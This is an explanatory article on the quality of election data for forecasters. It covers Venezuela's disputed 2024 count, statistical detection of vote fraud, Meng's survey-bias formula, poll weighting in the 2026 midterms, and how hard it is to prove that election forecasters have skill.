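The National Electoral Council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by 51.2% to 44.2%, with 80% of the tally sheets counted, and a few days later updated the result to 52.0% to 43.2%. The opposition's tally sheets, from about 83% of the voting machines, showed González ahead by 67% to 30%. An exit poll by Edison Research, the American firm that conducts exit polls for US television networks, had González winning by 65% to 31%, while one by Hinterlaces, a Venezuelan pollster that favoured the government, had Maduro winning by about 55% to 43%.

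Hinterlaces missed the margin in the council's final figures by about 3 points, while Edison missed it by about 43. Edison missed the margin in the tally sheets by about 3 points, while Hinterlaces missed it by nearly 50. The count a forecaster puts in the training data therefore determines which pollster looks accurate.

The tally sheets are much stronger evidence than the official results. Maduro's allies called the sheets forgeries, and the country's Supreme Court upheld his victory. But the council never published results for each voting machine, which would have allowed anyone to check the sheets. It blamed a cyberattack for delays in the count. The missing sheets could not have changed the winner, because González led by 4 million votes in the published ones. Those hold about 10.9 million votes, and the council's total was about 12.3 million, so only about 1.4 million votes were missing.

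The council's first announcement also contained an extreme case of round percentages. It gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704, which are 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total, 10,058,774, rounded to whole votes. A tenth of a percent of that total is about 10,000 votes, so the chance of a genuine count landing on the exact vote is about 1 in 10,000 for one candidate and 1 in 100 million for both Maduro and González. Somebody who had only the percentages and the total may have innocently calculated the votes from them for the announcement, but even then the published figures were not real counts.

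### Training a detector on simulated fraud

Few countries have results that experts know for certain to be clean or falsified, so researchers training a program to detect fraud have to invent examples. For *Novelty Detection for Election Fraud* (2022), Yamin, Jadali and colleagues simulated a country of 250 regions with about 2,000 people each. Each person's vote depended on attributes such as income, with some randomness added. The team polled 5% of the population and then deleted, added or switched votes in some regions. The team members who wrote the detector did not know how much fraud the others had put in.

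The detector predicts each region's result from the poll and demographically similar regions, and flags regions whose official result doesn't fit the prediction. In a clean election, it wrongly flagged 2 of the 250 regions. It caught none of the falsified regions when fraud affected 5% of their votes, but did well at higher levels, such as 40%.

At a rate of two false alarms in 250, Russia's 95,000 polling stations would produce about 760. The simulation also suits the detector unusually well, because income and similar attributes determine the simulated votes and the polls are unbiased. Honest results would look suspicious in a country where people are afraid of pollsters, and a falsified poll could make a falsified result look normal.

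Behrens (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Systematic Election Irregularities*, trained a program on many features of simulated returns at once, because a single test, such as the one for round numbers, misses irregularities that other tests might detect. He applied it to real results from Russia, Uganda and several Western European democracies. He thinks that no method can serve as a gold standard and that each should complement the others.

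Behrens also has a good way to tell fraud from innocent causes, at least in countries that hold several elections on the same day. A polling station should report about the same turnout in each election, but many in Ecuador did not. Careless officials lose ballots at random, so candidates lose votes in proportion to their support. If a candidate has 100 of 200 ballots and an official loses 40 at random, about 20 of them will be the candidate's, who still has 50%. If a thief takes 40 of the candidate's ballots, the share falls to 37.5%. If carelessness caused the turnout gaps, their size should therefore be unrelated to the winner's share.

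Behrens simulated elections with different amounts of fraud and looked for the simulation closest to the real data. The method recovered the right amount of fraud in simulated elections, and systematic manipulation fitted the Ecuadorian results well. A correlation could still arise innocently if the worst-trained officials happen to work in places that favour the winner.

All these detectors depend on their designers' assumptions about what fraud looks like. A program trained on ballot stuffing may miss the switched votes in Moscow, and officials who read the research can avoid reporting round numbers.

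### What a forecaster can do

The simplest remedy is to drop suspect elections from the training data. By Kobak and colleagues' test, that would leave only two of the seven Russian elections they studied, too few to fit a useful national model. Models that pool many countries can lose some elections and still have enough data, but the remaining data would come from countries with honest counts and may be a poor guide to how people vote elsewhere.

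Where independent counts exist, they are better than estimates like Shpilkin's. Observers can report the count from a random sample of polling stations, which gives an estimate of the national result with a known margin of error, or a party can publish its tally sheets, as Venezuela's opposition did. A forecaster who trains on estimates like Shpilkin's should include their uncertainty. For Russia in 2026, that means using the range of 9 to 18 million false votes instead of a single corrected figure.

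Otherwise forecasters should state that they are predicting the announced result. In the constructed example, an honest forecast would give 44% for the vote and 54% for the announcement, as long as the same officials do the counting. The second number is a prediction about the officials. The distinction mattered to Polymarket traders in 2024. Their contract on Venezuela's election relied mainly on official information but also allowed for credible reporting, and it paid out on González even though the council had declared Maduro the winner.

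## 2016: millions of survey answers and the same error

Where officials count votes honestly, researchers can compare each survey with the result and trace its error back to the cause. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard University, did this for the 2016 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won after most polls had put Hillary Clinton ahead. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a formula that splits the error of any survey into three parts. Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how many randomly chosen people would have been as informative as a huge biased sample.

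### The formula

Imagine a list of everybody in the population, N people in all, with two numbers beside each name. G is 1 if the person supports Trump and 0 if not. R is 1 if the person answered the survey and 0 if not. If n people answered, they are a share f = n/N of the population. Then:

survey average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first term, ρ (rho), is the correlation between answering the survey and supporting Trump. It is zero if his supporters are as likely to answer as everybody else, and negative if they are less likely. The middle term shrinks as the data cover more of the population and reaches zero when everybody has answered. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of G, which measures how divided people are. It is 0.5 in an evenly split race and 0 if everybody agrees, in which case a single answer is enough.

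The proof starts with the survey average, which equals the average of R × G divided by f, the average of R, because R × G is 1 only for Trump supporters who answered. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives the middle term, √((1 − f)/f).

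Ten voters, five of whom support Trump, are enough to check the formula. Four of the ten answer a survey, and only one of those four supports Trump, so the survey puts his support at 25%, which is 25 points too low. Here f is 0.4, so the middle term is 1.22, σ is 0.5, and the correlation between answering and supporting Trump is −0.41. The product of the three terms is −0.25, which matches the survey's error.

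The formula holds as long as people answer truthfully. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically within about 1/15,000 for the 230 million Americans who could vote in 2016. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing keeps ρ that small.

### 2.3 million answers worth 400

Meng guessed that all the polls in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign had together questioned up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. In *The XL-Files*, Meng compares this to 2,300 polls of 1,000 people each.

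He estimated ρ from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people whose organisers had checked public records to see which of them voted. He compared Trump's share among the 35,829 confirmed voters with the official result in each state and solved the formula for ρ. For Trump's supporters, ρ was negative in almost every state and averaged about −0.005, while for Clinton's it was close to zero.

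With f at 1%, the middle term is √99, or 9.95, and the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 points. If the country were evenly divided, the 2.3 million answers would put Trump at 47.5%. This would happen if 1.05% of other voters answered and 0.95% of Trump voters did, a difference of only one person in a thousand.

A random sample of n people in an even race has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 2.5 points when n is 400. The 2.3 million answers were therefore about as accurate as 400 random ones, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size. By the same calculation, the *Literary Digest*'s 2.4 million cards, which missed by 19.6 points, were about as accurate as a random sample of six people.

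The figure of 400 is an illustration and does not measure how good the 2016 polls were. Meng took ρ from raw answers, which pollsters adjust before publishing, and applied a correlation from a survey of roughly 0.03% of voters to a pool covering 1%. In the survey itself, a ρ of about −0.005 means that the raw answers put Trump roughly 14 points too low. A larger pool with the same mix of people would have been just as wrong, and worth about 13 random answers instead of 400. If ρ were −0.001, the 1% pool would be worth about 10,000.

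### Why more data gives false confidence

Increasing a survey's size reduces its stated margin of error but not its bias. The table shows surveys of different sizes in an evenly divided country where 95 Trump voters answer for every 105 other voters who do. Trump's share averages 47.5% at every survey size.

| Answers | Stated margin of error | Chance that the stated range includes the true 50% |
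|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 92% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 65% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 0.1% |
| 2.3 million | ±0.06 points | practically zero |

The smallest survey is the least precise, but its stated range is the most likely to contain the true value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He adds that no competent campaign manager would stop campaigning because a poll of 400 people predicted a win, but that some did stop in 2016 when millions of survey answers predicted one.

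The state results show the same pattern. The standard 95% range for Trump's share included the real result only in Vermont, Hawaii and Washington, D.C., all places with few voters. The range for Clinton's share included the real result in 26 of the 51 contests, still far short of 95%.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with the same survey, which then had 60,000 respondents. Among people who voted, ρ for Trump's supporters was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016, so the bias was smaller but persisted. Chooi calculates that the 4,035 respondents in California were as informative as a random sample of 13 people, and the 88 in Wyoming as a random sample of 17. The survey reached a similar fraction of voters in each state, with a similar bias, so the extra Californians added almost no information.

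Those two numbers overstate the survey's error because they include respondents who were undecided or did not plan to vote, which lowers Trump's share. But even when Chooi counted every "I'm not sure" as a vote for Trump, the survey understated his share across the states. This suggests that many of his voters were missing from the survey rather than hiding their choice in it.

Size helps when the data cover most of the population. Meng's paper began with the question of whether to trust a survey of 1% of people, 60% of whom respond, or an administrative file covering 80% of people who were not chosen at random. The middle term of the formula is 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the file, so the file is more accurate unless its correlation is at least 26 times as large as the survey's. But with a correlation of 0.05, answers from 115 million eligible voters, about half of the total, would give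 an estimate only as accurate as one from 400 random answers. Nobody has data on the intentions of even half of the electorate before a vote.

### Vaccination surveys with the same problem

In early 2021 two very large surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Delphi-Facebook survey collected about 250,000 answers a week from Facebook users, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021), which Meng co-wrote, compared both with the official count of people vaccinated.

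In the version that *Nature* published that December, Delphi-Facebook's estimate for May was 17 points too high and Household Pulse's was 14 points too high. The official count had errors too, but even a 5% error would leave gaps of at least 14 and 11 points. At one point, Delphi-Facebook's estimate from 250,000 answers was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. A much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 answers a week, came far closer.

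These errors remained after both large surveys had weighted their answers. Weighting widened their stated ranges, but Household Pulse's range still missed the true rate in almost every round, and Delphi-Facebook's was so narrow that it had practically no chance of including the true rate.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (2023) found something similar in India. From May to September 2021, an international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 answers, and a survey by the polling firm CVoter had 2,700. Both overstated vaccination, but the larger survey was further from the official figures.

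### The Xbox survey

The best reply to Meng is that forecasters don't have to use the raw average. Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman tried to show this with a sample about as unrepresentative as they could find. Goel recounts in Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* that Rothschild ran a poll on Xbox, Microsoft's games console, for the last 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Players could say once a day whether they supported Barack Obama or Mitt Romney.

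Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) collected more than 700,000 answers from about 345,000 players. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Romney, but Obama won 52% of the two-party vote.

The team corrected the answers by poststratification, which means estimating opinion within small groups and then adding the groups up in their true proportions. They did it in three steps:

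1. They divided the electorate into groups, called cells, by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. With two sexes, four categories each for race, age and education, 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.) and three categories for each of the rest, that makes 176,256 cells.
2. They estimated Obama's support in each cell. Since there were only about two players per cell, and many cells had none, they could not just take the average. They used a multilevel regression, a model that estimates how much each characteristic shifts support and then predicts every cell from its characteristics. For a state with thousands of players, the estimate depends mainly on their answers. For a state with very few, the model pulls the estimate towards the average for all states.
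3. They multiplied each cell's estimated support by its share of the electorate and added up the results. The shares came from exit polls at the 2008 election.

An invented example with four cells shows what the last step does, and why past vote matters so much.

| Cell | Share of sample | Share of electorate | Support for Obama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who voted for Obama in 2008 | 33% | 23% | 85% |
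| Other men | 60% | 24% | 8% |
| Women who voted for Obama in 2008 | 3% | 30% | 90% |
| Other women | 4% | 23% | 10% |

Obama's share in the raw sample is 36%. Correcting only for the excess of men raises it to just 40%, because most of the men and most of the women in the sample had not voted for him in 2008. Correcting for both sex and past vote raises it to 51%.

The actual corrected estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls. This is impressive for a sample of gamers, but the paper dates from September 2013, after the vote, so the team already knew the result when they described their model. They did at least take the cell shares from 2008, and using the 2012 exit polls instead makes almost no difference.

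Most polls showed a big swing to Romney after the first debate. Using the Xbox data, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that the mix of people answering had changed more than their voting intentions. Obama's supporters had become less willing to take polls after he debated badly. Correcting for age, sex, race and education did not remove the false swing, but adding party, ideology and past vote to the correction removed most of it.

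### What the correction needs

Poststratification needs accurate figures for the size of each cell. Censuses provide these for age and education, and election results provide them for past votes, but no census measures anger or trust in institutions. Trussler, in *Advanced Topics in Weighting*, gives the example of conservatives who avoid polls. A pollster can ask respondents how conservative they are, but does not know how many conservatives there are in the population and so cannot calculate the weight.

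It also requires the people in each cell who answer to resemble those who do not, which in Meng's terms means that the correlation between answering and opinion within the cell is close to zero. Wang and colleagues could get close to this because most people voted for the same party in 2012 as in 2008. Weighting by past vote was not enough to correct the *Literary Digest* poll.

Meng doubts that weighting can ever make a self-selected sample as good as a random one. In his formula for weighted averages, unequal weights increase the error unless they reduce the correlation enough to make up for it. Pollsters usually have to estimate the weights, and he sees no method that would bring the correlation down to the level of random sampling.

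Without assumptions about the people who don't answer, pollsters can learn very little from a poll. Chooi cites work by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, who calculated a total margin of error of about 49 points for a poll with a reported margin of about 3. If only 2% of people respond, the other 98% could in principle all support one candidate or all support the other. Nobody believes this extreme case, but it shows how much of a modern poll's precision comes from assumptions.

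Chooi proposes subtracting the bias found in previous surveys. Applying the average correlation from 2016 to the raw 2024 answers reduced the typical error (RMSE) in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. Chooi warns that this method depends on the correlation being similar in both elections. It was similar in 2016 and 2024, but Trump was the Republican candidate both times.

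### Who answers polls now

Very few people answer polls. Morris (2026), in *Non-voters lean Democratic again*, says that Pew Research Center's yearly mail survey gets a response rate of 30%, about 20 to 30 times that of a typical poll, which puts the typical poll at 1% to 1.5%. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3% for an August survey of its online panel, which also counts people who refused to join the panel or dropped out as nonrespondents. At rates this low, a difference of one person in a thousand between the parties' response rates is enough to cause the error in Meng's example.

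For years Pew argued against weighting polls by party or past vote. Kennedy (2026), writing with Scott Keeter in *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations*, explains that Pew changed its position because response rates had fallen steeply and the gap between the two parties' supporters in willingness to answer had grown. Young adults, people without a degree and people who don't use the internet are hard to reach, and according to Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, some of these groups are more likely to support Trump.

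In the autumn of 2026, the gap between Democratic and Republican response rates was large in some places. For a poll of Kansas, *The Washington Post* and George Mason University made more than 85,000 calls and sent nearly 50,000 text messages. *The Washington Post Just Gave Republicans Another Reason to Question the Midterm Polls* (Bolt, 2026) reports that 32% of the Democrats they reached completed the survey, compared with 12% of the Republicans. The poll showed the Republican senator, Roger Marshall, far behind his challenger, Adam Hamilton. Talking Points Memo's *Poll-mageddon* praised the *Post* for publishing the figures and its doubts about them, since pollsters often withhold a strange result or adjust it to match other polls.

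Weighting can correct the number of Republicans in a sample like this, but not which Republicans are in it, a point the political scientist Matthew Tyler makes in Pandey, Contreras and Caputo (2026), *The big unknown behind Democrats' polling leads*. If Republicans who take polls are more open to voting Democratic than those who don't, counting them more heavily exaggerates the Democrats' lead. Suppose 15% of Trump voters who answer polls now support the Democrats, compared with 8% of those who don't answer. If Trump voters are half of the electorate, a perfectly weighted poll will still overstate the Democrats' share by about 3.5 points. Some pollsters thought this was happening, according to Crilly (2026), *Why angry ex-Trumpers could be skewing midterm polls*.

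Weighting by past vote can also cause an error in the other direction, because people misreport how they voted. Nuttycombe and Foley found in *Total Recall Bias* that some people who had voted for Trump in 2024 and then turned against him no longer said they had voted for him. Suppose a sample contains 500 Trump voters, but only 480 admit it. The pollster concludes that Trump voters are underrepresented and counts each of the 480 as 1.04 people. Most of the 480 still support Trump, so the poll leans too far towards the Republicans. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated in October that this was making a typical national poll 1 to 2 points worse for the Democrats.

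Past vote is also a poor weighting target if the next electorate will be different. In exit polls for Virginia's 2025 governor's race, voters said they had backed Kamala Harris in 2024 by 11.7 points, about 6 points more than her actual lead in the state. Pollsters who weighted to the 2024 result therefore included too many Republicans who would stay home.

These choices can matter more than sampling error. Morris (2026) showed in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* that the Democrats' lead in his own poll changed with the party targets he chose. Douglas Rivers, chief scientist at the polling firm YouGov, got Democratic leads from 6 to 16 points from a single September survey, depending on how he identified likely voters. According to Pandey and colleagues, he called the 16-point figure "almost certainly an overstatement". The Democrats' actual lead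 was much closer to 16 than to 6.

After the election, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) confirmed that Democratic supporters had been more likely to take polls. On its own, this should have made the polls too favourable to the Democrats, but the final averages understated their lead. One likely reason is that the enthusiasm that led Democrats to answer polls also led them to vote. Trussler gives enthusiasm as an example of a factor that affects both and that pollsters cannot weight by. In 2016 many Trump supporters who ignored pollsters still voted. In 2026 a larger share of the Republicans who ignored them probably stayed at home, so some of the imbalance that pollsters corrected was a real difference in turnout.

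## 2016 to 2026: poll-based models and whether their skill can be proved

A poll-based model combines the dozens of conflicting polls available by the last weeks of a campaign, allows for their errors and estimates each candidate's chance of winning. Nate Silver popularized these models with FiveThirtyEight, the website he started in 2008. By 2016 *The New York Times*, *The Huffington Post* and the Princeton Election Consortium, an academic site, published their own. ABC News closed FiveThirtyEight in 2025. Silver now publishes his model at Silver Bulletin, and G. Elliott Morris, who ran FiveThirtyEight's forecasts after Silver left, runs FiftyPlusOne.

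### From polls to a probability

A model starts by averaging the polls. Suppose three firms have polled a Senate race, and each poll's weight depends on its sample size and halves with every ten days of age.

| Firm | Voters questioned | Age of poll | Democrat's lead | Firm's usual lean | Adjusted lead | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | new | 6 | 3 points Democratic | 3 | 50% |
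| B | 1,200 | 10 days | 5 | none | 5 | 30% |
| C | 1,600 | 20 days | 3 | 2 points Republican | 5 | 20% |

The weighted average lead is 5.1 points using the published leads and 4 points using the adjusted ones. Real models give sample size less influence than this because a bigger sample does not reduce bias. Many also give extra weight to firms with good records.

The model estimates a firm's lean by comparing its polls with other firms' polls of the same races at about the same time. This shows how much the firm's results differ from its competitors', but not whose are right. If all the firms miss the same voters, the adjustment doesn't correct the error.

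Many models, including FiftyPlusOne's, combine the polling average with fundamentals and experts' race ratings, which help most in races with few polls.

The modeler then estimates how wrong the blended figure could be. If such figures typically miss the final lead by 5 points, a 4-point lead is 0.8 of a typical error, and a bell curve gives the Democrat a 79% chance of winning. In August, when opinion still has time to change, the typical error might be 8 points, and the same lead would give the Democrat a 69% chance.

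The same arithmetic applies to FiftyPlusOne's August 2026 House forecast, which gave Democrats a lead of 7 points, plus or minus 5. According to Fisher, FiftyPlusOne and ElectIt both estimated that Democrats needed a lead of about 4 points to win half the seats, because the district map favoured Republicans. The forecast lead was therefore about 3 points larger than needed. If "plus or minus 5" is a 90% range, the typical error is also about 3 points, which implies an 84% chance of a Democratic win, close to the published 85%.

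To predict who will win a whole chamber or the Electoral College, forecasters simulate the election thousands of times. In each simulation, the computer adds a random error to the estimate for every race and counts the seats or electoral votes. If a party wins a majority in 7,900 of 10,000 simulations, its forecast probability of winning is 79%.

### Shared errors and the 2016 forecasts

The modeller also has to decide how strongly to correlate the random errors in different states. This choice mattered a great deal in 2016. On the eve of the election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning, *The New York Times* 85%, *The Huffington Post* 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%, though all four had access to much the same polls.

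Clinton led the polling averages in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but Donald Trump won each by less than a point, and with them the presidency. To simplify that race, suppose Clinton leads by 4 points in each state, the typical error is 5 points, and she becomes president unless she loses all three.

| Polling errors in the three states | Chance that she loses all three | Her chance of winning |
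|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1% | 99% |
| Partly shared | 8% | 92% |
| Identical | 21% | 79% |

If the errors in the three states are unrelated, she is very unlikely to lose all three, because the chance is 21% × 21% × 21%, or about 1%. If the errors are identical, a miss big enough to make her lose one state makes her lose all three. The middle row combines a shared error of 4 points with a separate error of 3 points in each state. Together they give a typical error of 5 points, because the squares of the errors add (16 + 9 = 25).

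All three rows use the same polls and the same typical error, so the whole range from 79% to 99% comes from the assumption about shared errors. The real models also differed in how much total error they allowed. Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, says a 99% forecast for Clinton can result from underestimating non-sampling errors, which researchers had been measuring for decades.

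Clinton's defeat is strong evidence against a forecast that gave her a 99% chance of winning. It is consistent with a 71% forecast, since events with a 29% chance happen often, but it does not prove that 71% was correct.

### How far polls miss

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), by Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and three members of the Xbox team, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical error on a candidate's share (RMSE) was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margins of error implied. A stated margin of plus or minus 3.5 points should therefore be about 7.

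The researchers also split the error into two parts. One part differs from poll to poll and mostly disappears when many polls are averaged. The other part is common to all polls of the same race, so averaging does not remove it. Its average size was about 2 points, or 4 points on the lead.

In 2020 the polls missed in the same direction as in 2016. State polls overstated Joe Biden's margin over Trump by about 4 points, according to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), a news report on Pew research. FiveThirtyEight had given Biden an 89% chance and he won, so the miss did little harm to the forecasters' reputations. Gelman points out that the error on the candidates' shares, about 2 points, was within the range the forecasts had allowed for.

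In 2024 polls underestimated Trump by about three points, as they had in 2016, according to Marc Novicoff of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026). The main models put the race at almost exactly 50–50, and Trump won all seven swing states. Models with shared errors often produce sweeps, so this one didn't prove that the models had failed, though some people took it that way. If seven states are tied and their errors are unrelated, one candidate or the other wins all seven only 1.6% of the time. With the partly shared errors of the 2016 example, it happens about 36% of the time.

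### Too few presidential elections

FiveThirtyEight named the right winner in three of the four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asked how long such a record would have to be to show skill. They calculated how many elections it would take for a forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who tosses a coin.

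Suppose the forecaster names the right winner 70% of the time and the pundit 50%. After 37 elections, the forecaster will have about 26 right on average and the pundit 18 or 19, a gap of 7.4. Both records depend partly on luck, so the gap has a standard deviation of about 4.1, the square root of 37 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5). The forecaster will therefore be ahead about 95% of the time after 37 presidential elections, which take 148 years.

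The table adds this example to figures from Grimmer and colleagues.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 70% | about 37 | about 148 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

After a single election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead of someone who picks the winner by tossing a coin. There is a 50% chance that they are tied and a 12.5% chance that the coin-tosser is ahead.

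It takes much longer to separate two competent forecasters. Grimmer and colleagues imagined elections in which the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, and a perfect forecaster who always gives that probability. That forecaster would need 204 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who always says 75%, and 2,588 years against one who always says 85%. These calculations assume that elections are independent and that the forecasters' skill never changes. Real forecasters revise their models after every election, which makes their records even harder to interpret.

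An obvious objection is that each presidential election has 56 separate contests, counting the states, Washington, D.C., and the districts of Maine and Nebraska. Grimmer and colleagues answer with a formula. If a forecaster calls N contests in each of T elections, and the errors in any two contests of the same election have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is:

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

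Here σ² is the variance of a single call, scored as right or wrong. Adding contests shrinks the first term, but only adding elections shrinks the second. The 56 contests of one election give as much information as about two independent contests if the correlation is 0.5, and fewer than nine if it is 0.1.

A forecaster who predicts the average state better than a rival can also be worse at predicting the presidency, because a few swing states decide the winner and the forecaster may do worse on those.

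Grimmer and colleagues also found that fundamentals models beat poll-based ones, on average, in 2016 and 2020, but they note that two elections cannot show which approach is better.

### Margins instead of winners

Gelman accepts much of this argument, including the point about states, but he thinks it goes too far in claiming that nobody can yet tell a good forecaster from a coin-tosser. He objects that Grimmer and colleagues score only whether a forecast picked the winner in that comparison. A model that predicted Ronald Reagan's 1984 landslide gets the same credit as a coin that happened to land on Reagan, even though the model also predicted a huge margin.

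Past election results partly support him. Forecasting an exact tie in the popular vote every time would have missed the margin by an average of 10 points from 1984 to 1996, but by only about 3 points from 2000 to 2024. A model that typically misses by 3 or 4 points would have easily beaten that forecast in the first period but not in the second. Gelman also concedes that national forecasts may not be much better than coin tosses if all future elections are as close as 2016 and 2020.

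Grimmer and colleagues replied that even a forecaster who is right 85% of the time and started in 1980 would not be distinguishable from the coin-tosser until 2028. A pundit who paid attention to the obvious cases would be even harder to beat. But this reply is again based only on whether forecasters pick the winner, so it does not answer Gelman's objection.

Morris, who also commented on Gelman's post, suggested comparing forecasters with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, a tougher benchmark than a coin flip. A forecaster deserves no credit for predicting that Wyoming will vote Republican, because everybody knows it will. He also noted that the polls limit a model's accuracy, since modellers can hardly correct a bias that all the polls share.

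Both sides agree that readers choosing between forecasting websites have no way to know which reasonable model is best. Gelman, who has worked on *The Economist*'s model, says this applies to that model too.

### The 2026 forecasts

The midterms of November 3, 2026 gave forecasters a new test. Two days later, Morris published his own model's final probabilities of a Democratic majority in each chamber, along with their Brier scores.

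| Forecaster | House | Brier score | Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | 0.005 | about 50% | 0.13–0.23 |
| Split Ticket | 92–93% | 0.006 | not given | not given |
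| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | not given | 0.13–0.23 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | not given | 0.13–0.23 |

On the morning of the vote, *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) put the House figure at 99%. The difference hardly affects the score.

Democrats won both chambers, with 260 House seats by December 4 and 56 seats in the Senate.

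Silver Bulletin had the best Senate score and ranked first overall on the six measures that Morris used, with FiftyPlusOne second. Morris concedes that small differences in modelling could have put any of the others first.

The House result is weak evidence for distinguishing even the first and last forecasters in the table. Democrats won, which FiftyPlusOne had called 98% likely and Decision Desk HQ 84% likely, so the result favours FiftyPlusOne by a factor of 98/84, or 1.17. It would take about 19 elections with the same forecasts and the same outcome, or 38 years, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. The Senate result is somewhat stronger evidence, favouring a forecast of 79% over a coin toss by a factor of about 1.6.

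Morris also reports that his FiftyPlusOne forecast of control of each chamber beat Kalshi's price on all 95 days from August 1 to the election. This comparison counts one result 95 times, because FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a higher probability than Kalshi did throughout. Its forecast was therefore better on every day because Democrats won, and it would have been worse on every day if Republicans had held both chambers.

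The same forecasts do worse on Gelman's preferred test, the size of the win. According to Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, the typical forecast had Democrats winning about 235 seats, some 25 too few. ElectIt's forecast, as Fisher reported on election day, gave them 54% of the two-party vote, but their 14-point lead is equivalent to about 57%. The results also exceeded the top of FiftyPlusOne's August ranges, 253 seats and a 12-point lead. The seat error followed from the vote error, so the two count as one miss, and opinion had three months to change after the August forecast. Still, the model with the best House score predicted the right winner but too small a margin.

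Two fundamentals forecasts described earlier, which predicted gains of 42 and 46 seats, were much closer to the final House total than the poll-based ones. Comparing the two kinds of model on Brier scores alone would have missed this difference.

Individual races show the same pattern. In the *Time* article *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected*, Jeyaretnam (2026) examined ten forecasts and found that Democrats won more than a dozen House seats that all ten had rated as toss-ups or as leaning Republican to some degree. Forecasts that rely on the same polls will tend to miss the same seats.

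### A miss in one direction

Democrats led the national polls by about 9 points and won by about 14. Morris calculated that they beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average across the House vote and individual races, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. This was the fourth-largest miss in his data, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. The average miss was almost identical in races for the Senate (3.3 points), House (3.3) and governor (3.2).

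In the first version of Keeter's analysis, Pew compared polling averages with the incomplete vote counts of November 4 in 27 races for senator and governor. Democrats beat their polls by at least 2 points in 23 of them, and the average difference was about 4 points. One exception was Pennsylvania, where the polls overstated Governor Josh Shapiro's lead by less than 3 points in a race he won by about 22.

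If each miss had been equally likely to favour either party, independently of the others, at least 23 of the 27 would favour the same party in only about one election in 3,200. Chance is an equally poor explanation for the error in the national average, which Kellner notes came from more than 20 polls. If each poll had questioned 1,000 people at random, the average's sampling error on a party's share would typically be about 0.35 points, but the actual error was 2.5 points.

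So the polls must have shared a cause of error, but this doesn't identify the cause or mean that polls are permanently biased against Democrats. The polls had overstated Democrats in the last three presidential elections, and Novicoff describes Democratic voters who remembered this and braced for disappointment. A modeller who therefore subtracted 3 points from the Democrats' lead in the polls would have forecast a lead of about 6 points for 2026, 8 points below the result.

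Polls had erred in the opposite direction in a more recent election. In Virginia's 2025 race for governor, the RealClearPolitics average had the Democrat Abigail Spanberger ahead by 10.2 points (Draeger, 2025, *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*), and she won by about 15. But few forecasters would have reversed a correction based on three presidential elections because of one or two states.

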